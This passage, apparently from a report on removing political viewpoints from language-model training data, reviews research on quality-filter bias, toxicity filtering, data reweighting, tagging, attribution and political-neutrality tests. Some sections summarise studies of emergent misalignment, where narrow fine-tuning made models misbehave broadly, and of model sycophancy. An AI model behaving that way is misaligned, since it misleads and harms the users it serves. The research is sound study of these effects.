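A filter can favour some people's writing without anyone intending it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter scores text from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools and compared the scores with facts about each school and its area.

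Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. For example, an urban population share 14 percentage points higher in a county was associated with a score one point higher. In a further analysis, the researchers added the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote. With the other factors held constant, a share 40 percentage points higher was associated with a score about 4.6 points lower, and house prices and rural location no longer made a significant difference.

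Gururangan and colleagues think wealth and geography are a more plausible explanation than parents' votes for how teenagers write. These factors overlap too much to separate cleanly in the data, and together they explain only about 16% of the variation in scores. Whatever the cause, a corpus built with this filter would contain less writing from Republican areas. Most school journalism is about sports, exams and events, so the corpus would not necessarily contain fewer Republican arguments.

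An article's subject affected its score far more than its origin did. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so the filter would have raised the share of political writing in a corpus. News from reliable and unreliable outlets received similar scores, so the filter did not favour accuracy.

Later work found the same kind of bias in other filters. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Removing the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored lowest would exclude 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 37% of game developers' pages. Across the model-based quality filters, pages by people in less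 prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

Not all of these preferences disadvantage conservatives. One filter scored pages by how well a model of Wikipedia's language predicted them. When it kept the top tenth of all pages, it kept 19% of those from sites about God and church. A program for detecting English, used the same way, kept 32% of pages by people who called themselves Christians.

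Filters can also favour one dialect over another. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American text. By counting documents in C4 with and without its list of obscene words, the researchers also estimated that the list removed about 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. However, the classifier was unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half the documents, and many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

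Newer quality filters often select pages for educational value, but they may still reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data. Similarly, if most of a political classifier's examples of conservative argument came from talk radio, or most of its examples of progressive argument came from student newspapers, it might learn to recognise the style of those sources as well as the arguments.

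### How much ordinary curation changes a corpus's politics

The best available comparison suggests that these preferences don't tilt a corpus much. Ceron and colleagues compared four pretraining corpora with different sources and filters and found very similar stance scores (the average correlation of 0.96 mentioned earlier). All four fell on the same side of each policy.

The strength of the stances varied more. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, differed significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign and economic policy. On economic policy, the stance was about twice as strong in one pair as in the other.

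Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 come from the same laboratory, but Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered. The classifier labelled 4.9% of Dolmino 3 as left or right, compared with 6.0% of Dolma 3, and the ratio of left to right was similar in both. The stricter filtering seems to have reduced the share of political text without changing its balance much.

This is good evidence that ordinary curation changes a corpus's political direction very little, but it has limits. All four corpora had already been filtered to some degree, so the comparison cannot show how they differ from the raw web. The correlation also covers only eight policies, so there could be an undetected change on another, such as gun control. And ordinary filters do not select text by its politics, so a filter that deliberately removed one side's arguments could still change a corpus's direction.

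### Truthfulness and political leaning

Selecting for a quality that seems unrelated to politics can still have a political effect. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found a case of this in reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to give high-scoring ones. The researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets that covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. They first searched for and removed political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

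They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. Larger models usually leaned further left. The left-leaning statements had an especially large advantage on labour unions and also scored higher on climate and energy, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

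The researchers checked whether simple wording patterns could explain the result, such as false statements and right-leaning ones both containing "not" more often. Wording may explain the lean for the everyday facts, but not for the other three datasets. The cause remains unknown. One possibility is that left-leaning statements about climate are more often accurate. Another is that the models learned during pretraining to associate careful science writing with left-wing views. Neither explains why training on science questions would affect a model's answers about the death penalty.

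The experiment added training examples rather than removing them, so it applies to filtering only by analogy. If models do link accuracy with some left-wing positions, filtering out those positions might weaken a model's preference for accurate statements on the same topics. Filtering only for accuracy could also shift the model's politics. A test of either filter should therefore measure both accuracy and political stance.

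### Recognising and answering a view

A model that has rarely seen a view may be bad at dealing with it. The closest evidence concerns toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on versions of C4 from which they had removed different amounts of toxic text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered versions wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it, even though every model had been trained further on labelled examples of toxic text before the test. The models that identified it best were trained on a version missing the least toxic 8% of documents.

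The filter also affected unrelated abilities. The strictest version kept 61% of the documents and lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the drop may simply be due to less training data. Less data cannot be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of the documents raised the average by 0.7%. The quality filters also made models more likely to produce toxic text, so the two kinds of filter would partly counteract each other if a developer combined them.

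In a newer experiment on a small corpus, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the total, which made the model less biased but slightly worse at its tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, while the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text.

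Recognition matters for political text too. A website might use a model to find white nationalist posts or calls for revolutionary violence, and a student might ask it for the best case on each side of the abortion debate. If a filter removed arguments against abortion but left the many rebuttals of them, the model would know those arguments mainly from their opponents. If it removed arguments for socialism, the model would know socialism mainly from its critics. Such a model might identify the view but explain it in a way its supporters would not accept, though nobody has tested this.

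Training on unwanted text may even make unwanted behaviour easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps, then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

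| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference was largest with steering, in which researchers identify the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and push the model away from it as it generates text.

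Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it can keep separate, so rare ones overlap with others. If its training data contains little toxic text, pushing it away from toxicity also disturbs other concepts that share the same internal pattern. More examples give toxicity a more distinct pattern. In a miniature model, the overlap shrank with more examples of a rare feature. In the larger models, simple classifiers using the models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

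With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again at higher shares. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The models had only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than commercial models. The added posts came from a political board, but the researchers measured toxicity, not political opinion. Their result makes it plausible that a model trained on committed arguments from both sides would be easier to keep even-handed on immigration, but it does not establish this.

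O'Brien and colleagues cite another study in which harmful training data sometimes made models safer, perhaps because a model has to learn about harmful behaviour to avoid it. If that also holds for a model's propensities, as they suspect, a filter against a political slant could backfire.

The main evidence on the other side comes from medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep than filtering whole documents. They could still align the resulting models on medical subjects, so developers can sometimes shape how a model behaves on a subject it hasn't read about. But medical terms are easier to pick out than political arguments. In the earlier example about working forty hours a week and paying the rent, no single word expresses the argument,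 so a token filter would have to remove most of the sentence.

### Changes far from the subject

Training on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write computer code with security flaws. It then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

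Harmless data can have this effect too. In a second project, on what they called "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it took on an unexpected identity in other conversations.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a bad character already latent in the model, the model infers an intention or context from the data, or the effect comes from the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the first explanation, though its experiments used only one model. They identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it without any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as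 45.4%.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran a political version of the experiment in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The copy trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the copy trained on left-leaning answers moved left. Answers about everyday choices such as food and holidays also shifted, but answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models' scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's score.

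Some answers became extreme. The researchers scored replies to deliberately leading questions from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. On questions that invited hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09 and the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28. On questions that invited hard-left views, the original scored 0.11 and the copy trained on left-leaning economics scored 0.37. However, the right-leaning copy also scored 0.31 on the hard-left questions, so part of the change looks like a general increase in extreme content of any kind.

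Taste in music also had an effect. One set of 100 answers came from an imagined conservative, working-class American who liked country music. After training on them, the model gave extreme replies to open questions asking for opinions of various social groups 51% of the time, while the original model never gave any.

The balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, whereas Fulay and colleagues' factual statements mostly produced reward models that leaned left. The experiments used different models and measures, but together they show that data that its makers consider neutral can move a model in either direction.

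All these experiments added examples through fine-tuning, so it is a conjecture that removing text from a pretraining corpus would have similar effects. Graham and colleagues used few examples, but these all leaned the same way and came at the end of training, whereas a filtered corpus still contains billions of documents by people of every character. In the closest experiment with removal, Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, and this changed how models behaved in scenarios about AI, the same subject that was filtered.

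Removing a viewpoint might plausibly have a wider effect by changing what the model associates with it. GPT-4.1 evidently associates views on economics with views on crime and tastes in music, probably because they occur together in its training text. If a filter deleted measured essays in favour of lower taxes but missed abusive posts by people who also want lower taxes, it could strengthen the model's association between the policy and the abuse. The same could happen with a left-wing policy, such as a higher minimum wage.

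### A filter against "right-wing views"

Suppose a developer filters right-wing arguments out of a corpus of a million documents. Of these, 20,000 make a right-wing argument and 30,000 are religious, including 3,000 that do both. The filter catches 75% of the documents that make a right-wing argument. Among the rest, it wrongly flags 10% of the religious documents and 0.5% of the others, because it learned from its training examples to associate Christianity with conservatism.

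The filter deletes 2,250 of those 3,000, along with 2,700 of the other 27,000 religious documents. This removes 16.5% of the religious text but only 2.2% of the whole corpus, and more than half of the deleted religious documents make no right-wing argument. The filter's overall false positive rate is still below 0.8%, so a developer who checked only that rate would not notice the disproportionate loss of religious text. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should measure deletions separately for each subject.

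A political filter could remove text about rural life for a similar reason. Gun laws were among the subjects typical of the documents that Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled right-leaning, and a crude filter against right-wing views could delete hunting guides along with arguments against gun control. Quality filters like GPT-3's already score rural school newspapers lower, so a political filter might add to an existing shortage of rural text. A filter against left-wing views could also delete pages about farming, because farming in California was a typical subject of documents labelled left-leaning.

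A filter might remove veterans' memoirs and regimental histories because a classifier mislabels their patriotic tone as a political position. If academic histories and anti-war writing remained, the model would still learn the facts of a battle, but a narrower range of reasons why soldiers fought in it.

The developer could measure each subject in the corpus and then test the finished model on it.

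| Subject | Measure in the corpus, before and after | Test of the model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Number of sermons, prayers, church notices and works of theology, by denomination | Can it explain a Baptist or Catholic teaching in terms that believers accept? |
| Rural life | Number of pages on farming, hunting and small towns, and of pages by people who live there | Does it advise on a sick calf or a dry well as accurately as on renting a flat? |
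| Military history | Number of memoirs, unit histories and academic works, by war and country | Can it recount a campaign accurately and give the best case for and against the war? |

People should also read a sample of the deleted documents, and the questions used in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) are helpful for this. The researchers asked two annotators whether they would remove a sentence, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters for harmful text had flagged. The share for a whole corpus could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. For a political filter, the annotators should include people who hold the view it targets.

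The developer could check for lost ability by asking the model to recognise, explain and rebut right-wing arguments. Conservatives could judge the explanations without knowing which model had written them, and progressives could do the same for left-wing arguments. The developer could check for wider changes with questions on subjects far from the filter's target, such as Graham and colleagues' questions about food and holidays, with jigsaw puzzles as a control.

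These results would mean little without comparison models like those suggested earlier for the immigration experiment, one trained after random deletions and one after a similar filter against the other side. The second would show whether filtering out the other side similarly weakens a model on labour history, city life and the history of protest. The developer should also repeat the tests after post-training, because in Li and colleagues' experiment the model that looked worse straight after pretraining turned out better once the researchers had treated both models.

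## What could be specified instead?

When a customer or an official asks for a model without left-wing or right-wing views, the developer has options besides deleting those views from the training data or refusing the request. A narrower filtering criterion might be enough. The developer could also keep the documents and change how the model learns from them, or leave the corpus alone and specify the model's answers. Someone still has to make a political choice in each case, but some of these choices are easier to see and dispute than others.

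### A list of propositions

A developer can replace a broad label with a list of propositions and sort documents by whether they support each one, oppose it or do neither. Ceron and colleagues already label stances this way, using the instructions described earlier. Their language model labels a text "neutral" if its conflicting positions balance. It also records whether the text discusses the policy at all, which distinguishes a neutral article about immigration from a text on an unrelated subject.

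The developer from the six-document example could rewrite "remove left-wing views" like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | English-language documents about American policy |
| Propositions | The state should raise the minimum wage, place fewer limits on immigration, set stricter limits on carbon emissions, and raise taxes on the rich |
| Remove | Any document whose overall argument supports at least one proposition, openly or by unmistakable implication, even if it opposes another |
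| Keep | News reports, histories and statements of fact that recommend nothing, and quotations that the author does not endorse |
| Doubtful cases | Judge satire by its intended meaning, and keep any document on which trained labellers still disagree |

A filter against right-wing views would use the same rules with the four propositions reversed. Either version needs borderline examples, such as these for the left-wing list:

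| Document | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A news report that quotes six supporters of a higher minimum wage and one opponent | Keep | The reporter endorses neither side |
| A history that calls a 1965 immigration law "long overdue" | Keep | The author approves of a past decision but proposes nothing now |
| A charity's guide to applying for asylum | Keep | It explains the current law and does not argue for changing it |
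| A forum thread with ten posts for higher taxes on the rich and nine against | Keep | The positions roughly balance |
| A recipe that ends "and tax the billionaires!" | Remove | The only political position in the text is explicit |

Some of these results are awkward. The filter keeps the news report even though its choice of quotations is slanted, and it removes the whole recipe because of four words. The developer could cut only the recipe's last sentence, but would then need a rule for when to edit a document instead of deleting it.

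Safety researchers already separate text about a harm from text that does harm. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) labels each web page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories of harm. One of the models that Ceron and colleagues tested for classifying stances averaged 77% precision and 88% recall across their eight policies. Its precision ranged from 69% for law and order to 85% for environmental protection. As with their leaning classifier, precision would be lower on a whole corpus.

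Whoever requests the filter must choose the propositions. The rules include no reason why these four represent the left, or why abortion and gun control are missing. The developer should therefore describe the filter as removing arguments for four named policies, and publish the list so that people can object to it.

### Changing the proportions

A developer can also keep every document and change how often it appears in training. In a sample of RefinedWeb, Ceron and colleagues' stance classifier found 839 documents that supported expanded environmental protection and 217 that opposed it. Using each opposing document about 3.9 times as often as each supporting one would make the two sides appear equally often.

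Someone has to justify equality as the target, since the developer could instead match public or expert opinion. Reweighting documents to balance views on one policy can also change the balance on another. The same sample had 234 documents in favour of restrictive migration policy and 280 against. Suppose 54 of the 217 documents against environmental protection also favour restrictive migration policy. Counting each of those 54 documents 3.9 times would change the migration balance to about 390 in favour and 280 against.

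Counting documents also assumes that each one has the same influence. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) found that a document's influence also depends on its style. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on sets of 100 short passages about animal welfare. The sets came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the writer sounded certain. They measured how strongly each copy preferred a pro-animal answer to one that acknowledged the concern but reached another conclusion. Passages with confident claims or moral vocabulary produced a stronger preference than their matched counterparts, and hedged passages produced a weaker one. Nine of the ten features had an effect in the same direction on a larger model.

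These differences are between matched sets, and most of the sets left Llama less favourable to animals than it was before the extra training. Still, the experiment suggests that fiery editorials from one party and cautious policy papers from the other might not affect a model equally, even in equal numbers.

Adding new arguments for the weaker side would avoid repeating old ones. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding text also changed models more than removing text did. But someone would have to write or select the arguments, and if a language model wrote them, they could reflect its slant.

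### Tagging documents by viewpoint

Tags could help a model learn a view as something that particular people believe. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text for most of pretraining. The last part of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. Adding a suitable address to a prompt can then steer the model's behaviour. A developer could similarly put "Essay arguing for a higher minimum wage" before one document and "Essay arguing against a higher minimum wage" before another.

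Tags can also suppress a view. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe text, then discouraged the trained model from writing anything likely to lead to the marker. A developer could do the same with every argument for immigration or every argument against it.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with tags were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, though not from a long one. This could matter for political questions, since many are only a line long.

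None of these experiments used political tags, but the comparison in *MAPLE* (2026) would also work with tags for political stance. *MAPLE* trained 33 models from scratch on news articles, with and without tags for the web address, country and continent. Someone would still have to define the stances and label the documents, but mistakes would do less damage than in a filter, because a wrongly tagged history of a union would remain in the corpus.

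### Selecting documents by their effect

Instead of judging what a document argues, a developer could try to measure how it affects the model. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. One common method, influence functions, estimates how a model's error on a query q would change if someone retrained the model without document z:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

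L is the model's prediction error on a text. The gradient ∇L describes how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the error over the training data. The score is high when the changes that help the model predict z also help it predict q. If q is "The country should admit fewer immigrants", high-scoring documents should make this sentence more likely.

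Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether such scores identify the right text. They trained small models with and without sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm where the models had learned it, and then calculated the scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A political filter based on these scores could therefore delete documents that make no political argument. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that tests have given conflicting results on whether gradient-based methods find relevant documents better than simple word matching does.

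Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied attribution to Wikipedia edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, an advocacy group to which one of them belongs. In a test where the group had written half the documents, its text made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same subjects, such as how many shops a supermarket has, the share was 52%, close to chance.

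Brazilek and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that the edits shape how models discuss animal welfare. They measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells people, and did not compare the edits with other writing about animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn later criticised this kind of measure because its scores can reflect familiar vocabulary rather than a stance. They also found that scores for single documents were unstable when the passages were closely matched.

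Attribution has had some success in selecting data that affects behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to choose training data that made models more or less misaligned. The researchers could not explain what the influential examples had in common, and the most influential ones differed between models. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the single query with a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, which worked better for filtering out data that caused misalignment.

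Other behaviour may be spread too widely across the training data to remove by deleting examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000 training examples, but deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. A political slant is probably spread just as widely.

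Someone also has to choose the queries and the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer should therefore commit to both choices before seeing any scores.

### Defining acceptable answers

Political requests are usually about a model's answers, so a developer could define acceptable answers directly. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025), Stray proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show people on each side of a dispute several possible answers and ask whether each one represents their view fairly alongside other views. Among the answers that both sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval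 rate. If 80% of gun-rights supporters and 30% of gun-control supporters approve of one answer, while 55% of each group approve of another, the developer should choose the second.

Stray rejects the simpler goal of a model that never changes anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments. Accuracy alone is not enough either, since a selection of true facts can mislead. As an example, Stray generated three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide and predicted that the one with arguments on both sides would do best, but did not survey anyone. Stray suggests that even the best answer on such a topic might win only 20% approval from each side. Someone must also decide who the sides are and which positions have enough support to include.

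Developers have mostly used language models as graders instead of surveying people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. Its GPT-5 thinking model then scored answers from 0 (no bias) to 1.

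The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure includes responses on non-political topics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to paired requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

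Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models under test. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. However, the two models did not always apply the same standard of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

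### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also use such tests as a training signal. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models to respond consistently to related prompts, giving the same answer whether or not the user had expressed a preference for a wrong one.

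*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to politics. In its test, a model has to praise and criticise both sides of 50 pairs of topics, each matching a left-wing topic with a right-wing counterpart, such as socialism with capitalism. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for each side, and "helpfulness consistency" measures whether it gives full answers. A model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging everything, or on helpfulness consistency by writing propaganda for anyone who asks, so Phan and colleagues trained for both.

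For each sentiment topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. A grader placed the model's answer between them on a five-point scale, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. They multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness, so an evasive answer received a low reward even if it was balanced. The training used about 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
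|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Some improvement was to be expected, because the graders in training and testing used the same list of manipulative techniques. Anthropic's paired requests are a more independent check, and the trained model's score on them rose from 82% to 98%. The results show that a developer can substantially change a model's political behaviour without deleting any pretraining data.

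### Who chooses the topics, pairs and graders?

Critics can object that these methods only move the contested judgement elsewhere. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the two main American parties, so a question that both parties ignore could be missing. Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but someone might think Reagan's true counterpart is Franklin Roosevelt. Their midpoint also depends on the two examples. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, an answer halfway between them will lean right, as they acknowledge in more general terms.

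Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. A model that describes the evidence correctly will make a stronger case that humans are warming the climate than that they are not, and a stronger case that rent control shrinks the supply of rented homes than that it expands it. A grader that expects equally strong evidence on both sides would mark the model down in both cases. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but its even-handedness score does not measure accuracy.

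The wording of a grader's instructions can have side effects too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to emphasise or suppress various values. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement with users than suppressing it, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity" produced less.

The objection is correct that the political judgement remains, but it is much easier to inspect. Anthropic has published its paired requests and its instructions to the grader, so a critic can read them, replace the pairs that seem unfair and run the test again, which nobody can do with hundreds of millions of deleted documents.

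### Documenting the corpus instead of correcting it

Ceron and colleagues want developers to document a corpus's political composition rather than aim for balance, so that other people can trace a model's behaviour to its data. They consider real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism that violate constitutions or human rights. They want policymakers to require the documentation, but a vendor can satisfy the American budget office's memorandum without describing the training data.

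Documentation also requires definitions. Ceron and colleagues' figures depend on their choice of eight policies and on a classifier that misses more left-leaning than right-leaning text. But another team can correct a published table, whereas a developer who deletes the wrong documents may have to train the model again. Documentation works best alongside tests of the model's answers, because a description of the data will not satisfy a customer who dislikes those answers.

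### Testing a filter before using it

A developer who still wants to remove a viewpoint can try the filter on a small scale first.

1. **Draft the criterion.** Write down the propositions, exclusions and borderline examples, and decide in advance which results would justify using the filter.
2. **Label a pilot sample twice.** Ask people from the left and the right to label the same documents separately, including many near misses.
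3. **Report agreement.** Give Cohen's kappa and the percentage of agreement for each proposition, and keep the individual labels.
4. **Audit the errors on each side.** Read samples of deleted and kept documents, and compare the error rates with those of a mirror-image filter that targets the opposite propositions.
5. **Train small models.** Use the four corpora suggested earlier for the immigration experiment: complete, filtered, filtered for the opposite side, and reduced at random.
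6. **Compare stances and abilities.** Test the models before and after identical post-training.

Percentage agreement alone can hide a problem in the pilot. When Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators which sentences they would remove, the annotators agreed 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The developer can rewrite unclear rules and test them on new documents, but should report any disagreement that follows the labellers' politics.

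The models in the comparison should start from the same initial parameters, as those of Sindlinger and colleagues did. The developer should also repeat each training run several times, because results vary by chance. To test stance, the developer could use Brazilek and Dunn's method of offering each model two answers that use nearly the same words but reach opposite conclusions about, say, the minimum wage. Otherwise, a filtered model might seem to have changed its position only because its training data contained fewer of the relevant words. The ability tests should cover general knowledge as well as the removed view.

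Suppose the models trained on the full corpus prefer the answer in favour of a higher minimum wage 60% of the time, compared with 59% after random deletions and 52% after the filter. If repeated runs differ by about two points, the filter has probably lowered that rate by seven or eight points. If the filtered models also explain the case for a higher minimum wage less accurately, whoever asked for the filter has to decide whether the change is worth that loss. The developer should then repeat the comparison with a few larger models, since several of the effects Brazilek and Dunn measured were weaker in the larger of their two models.
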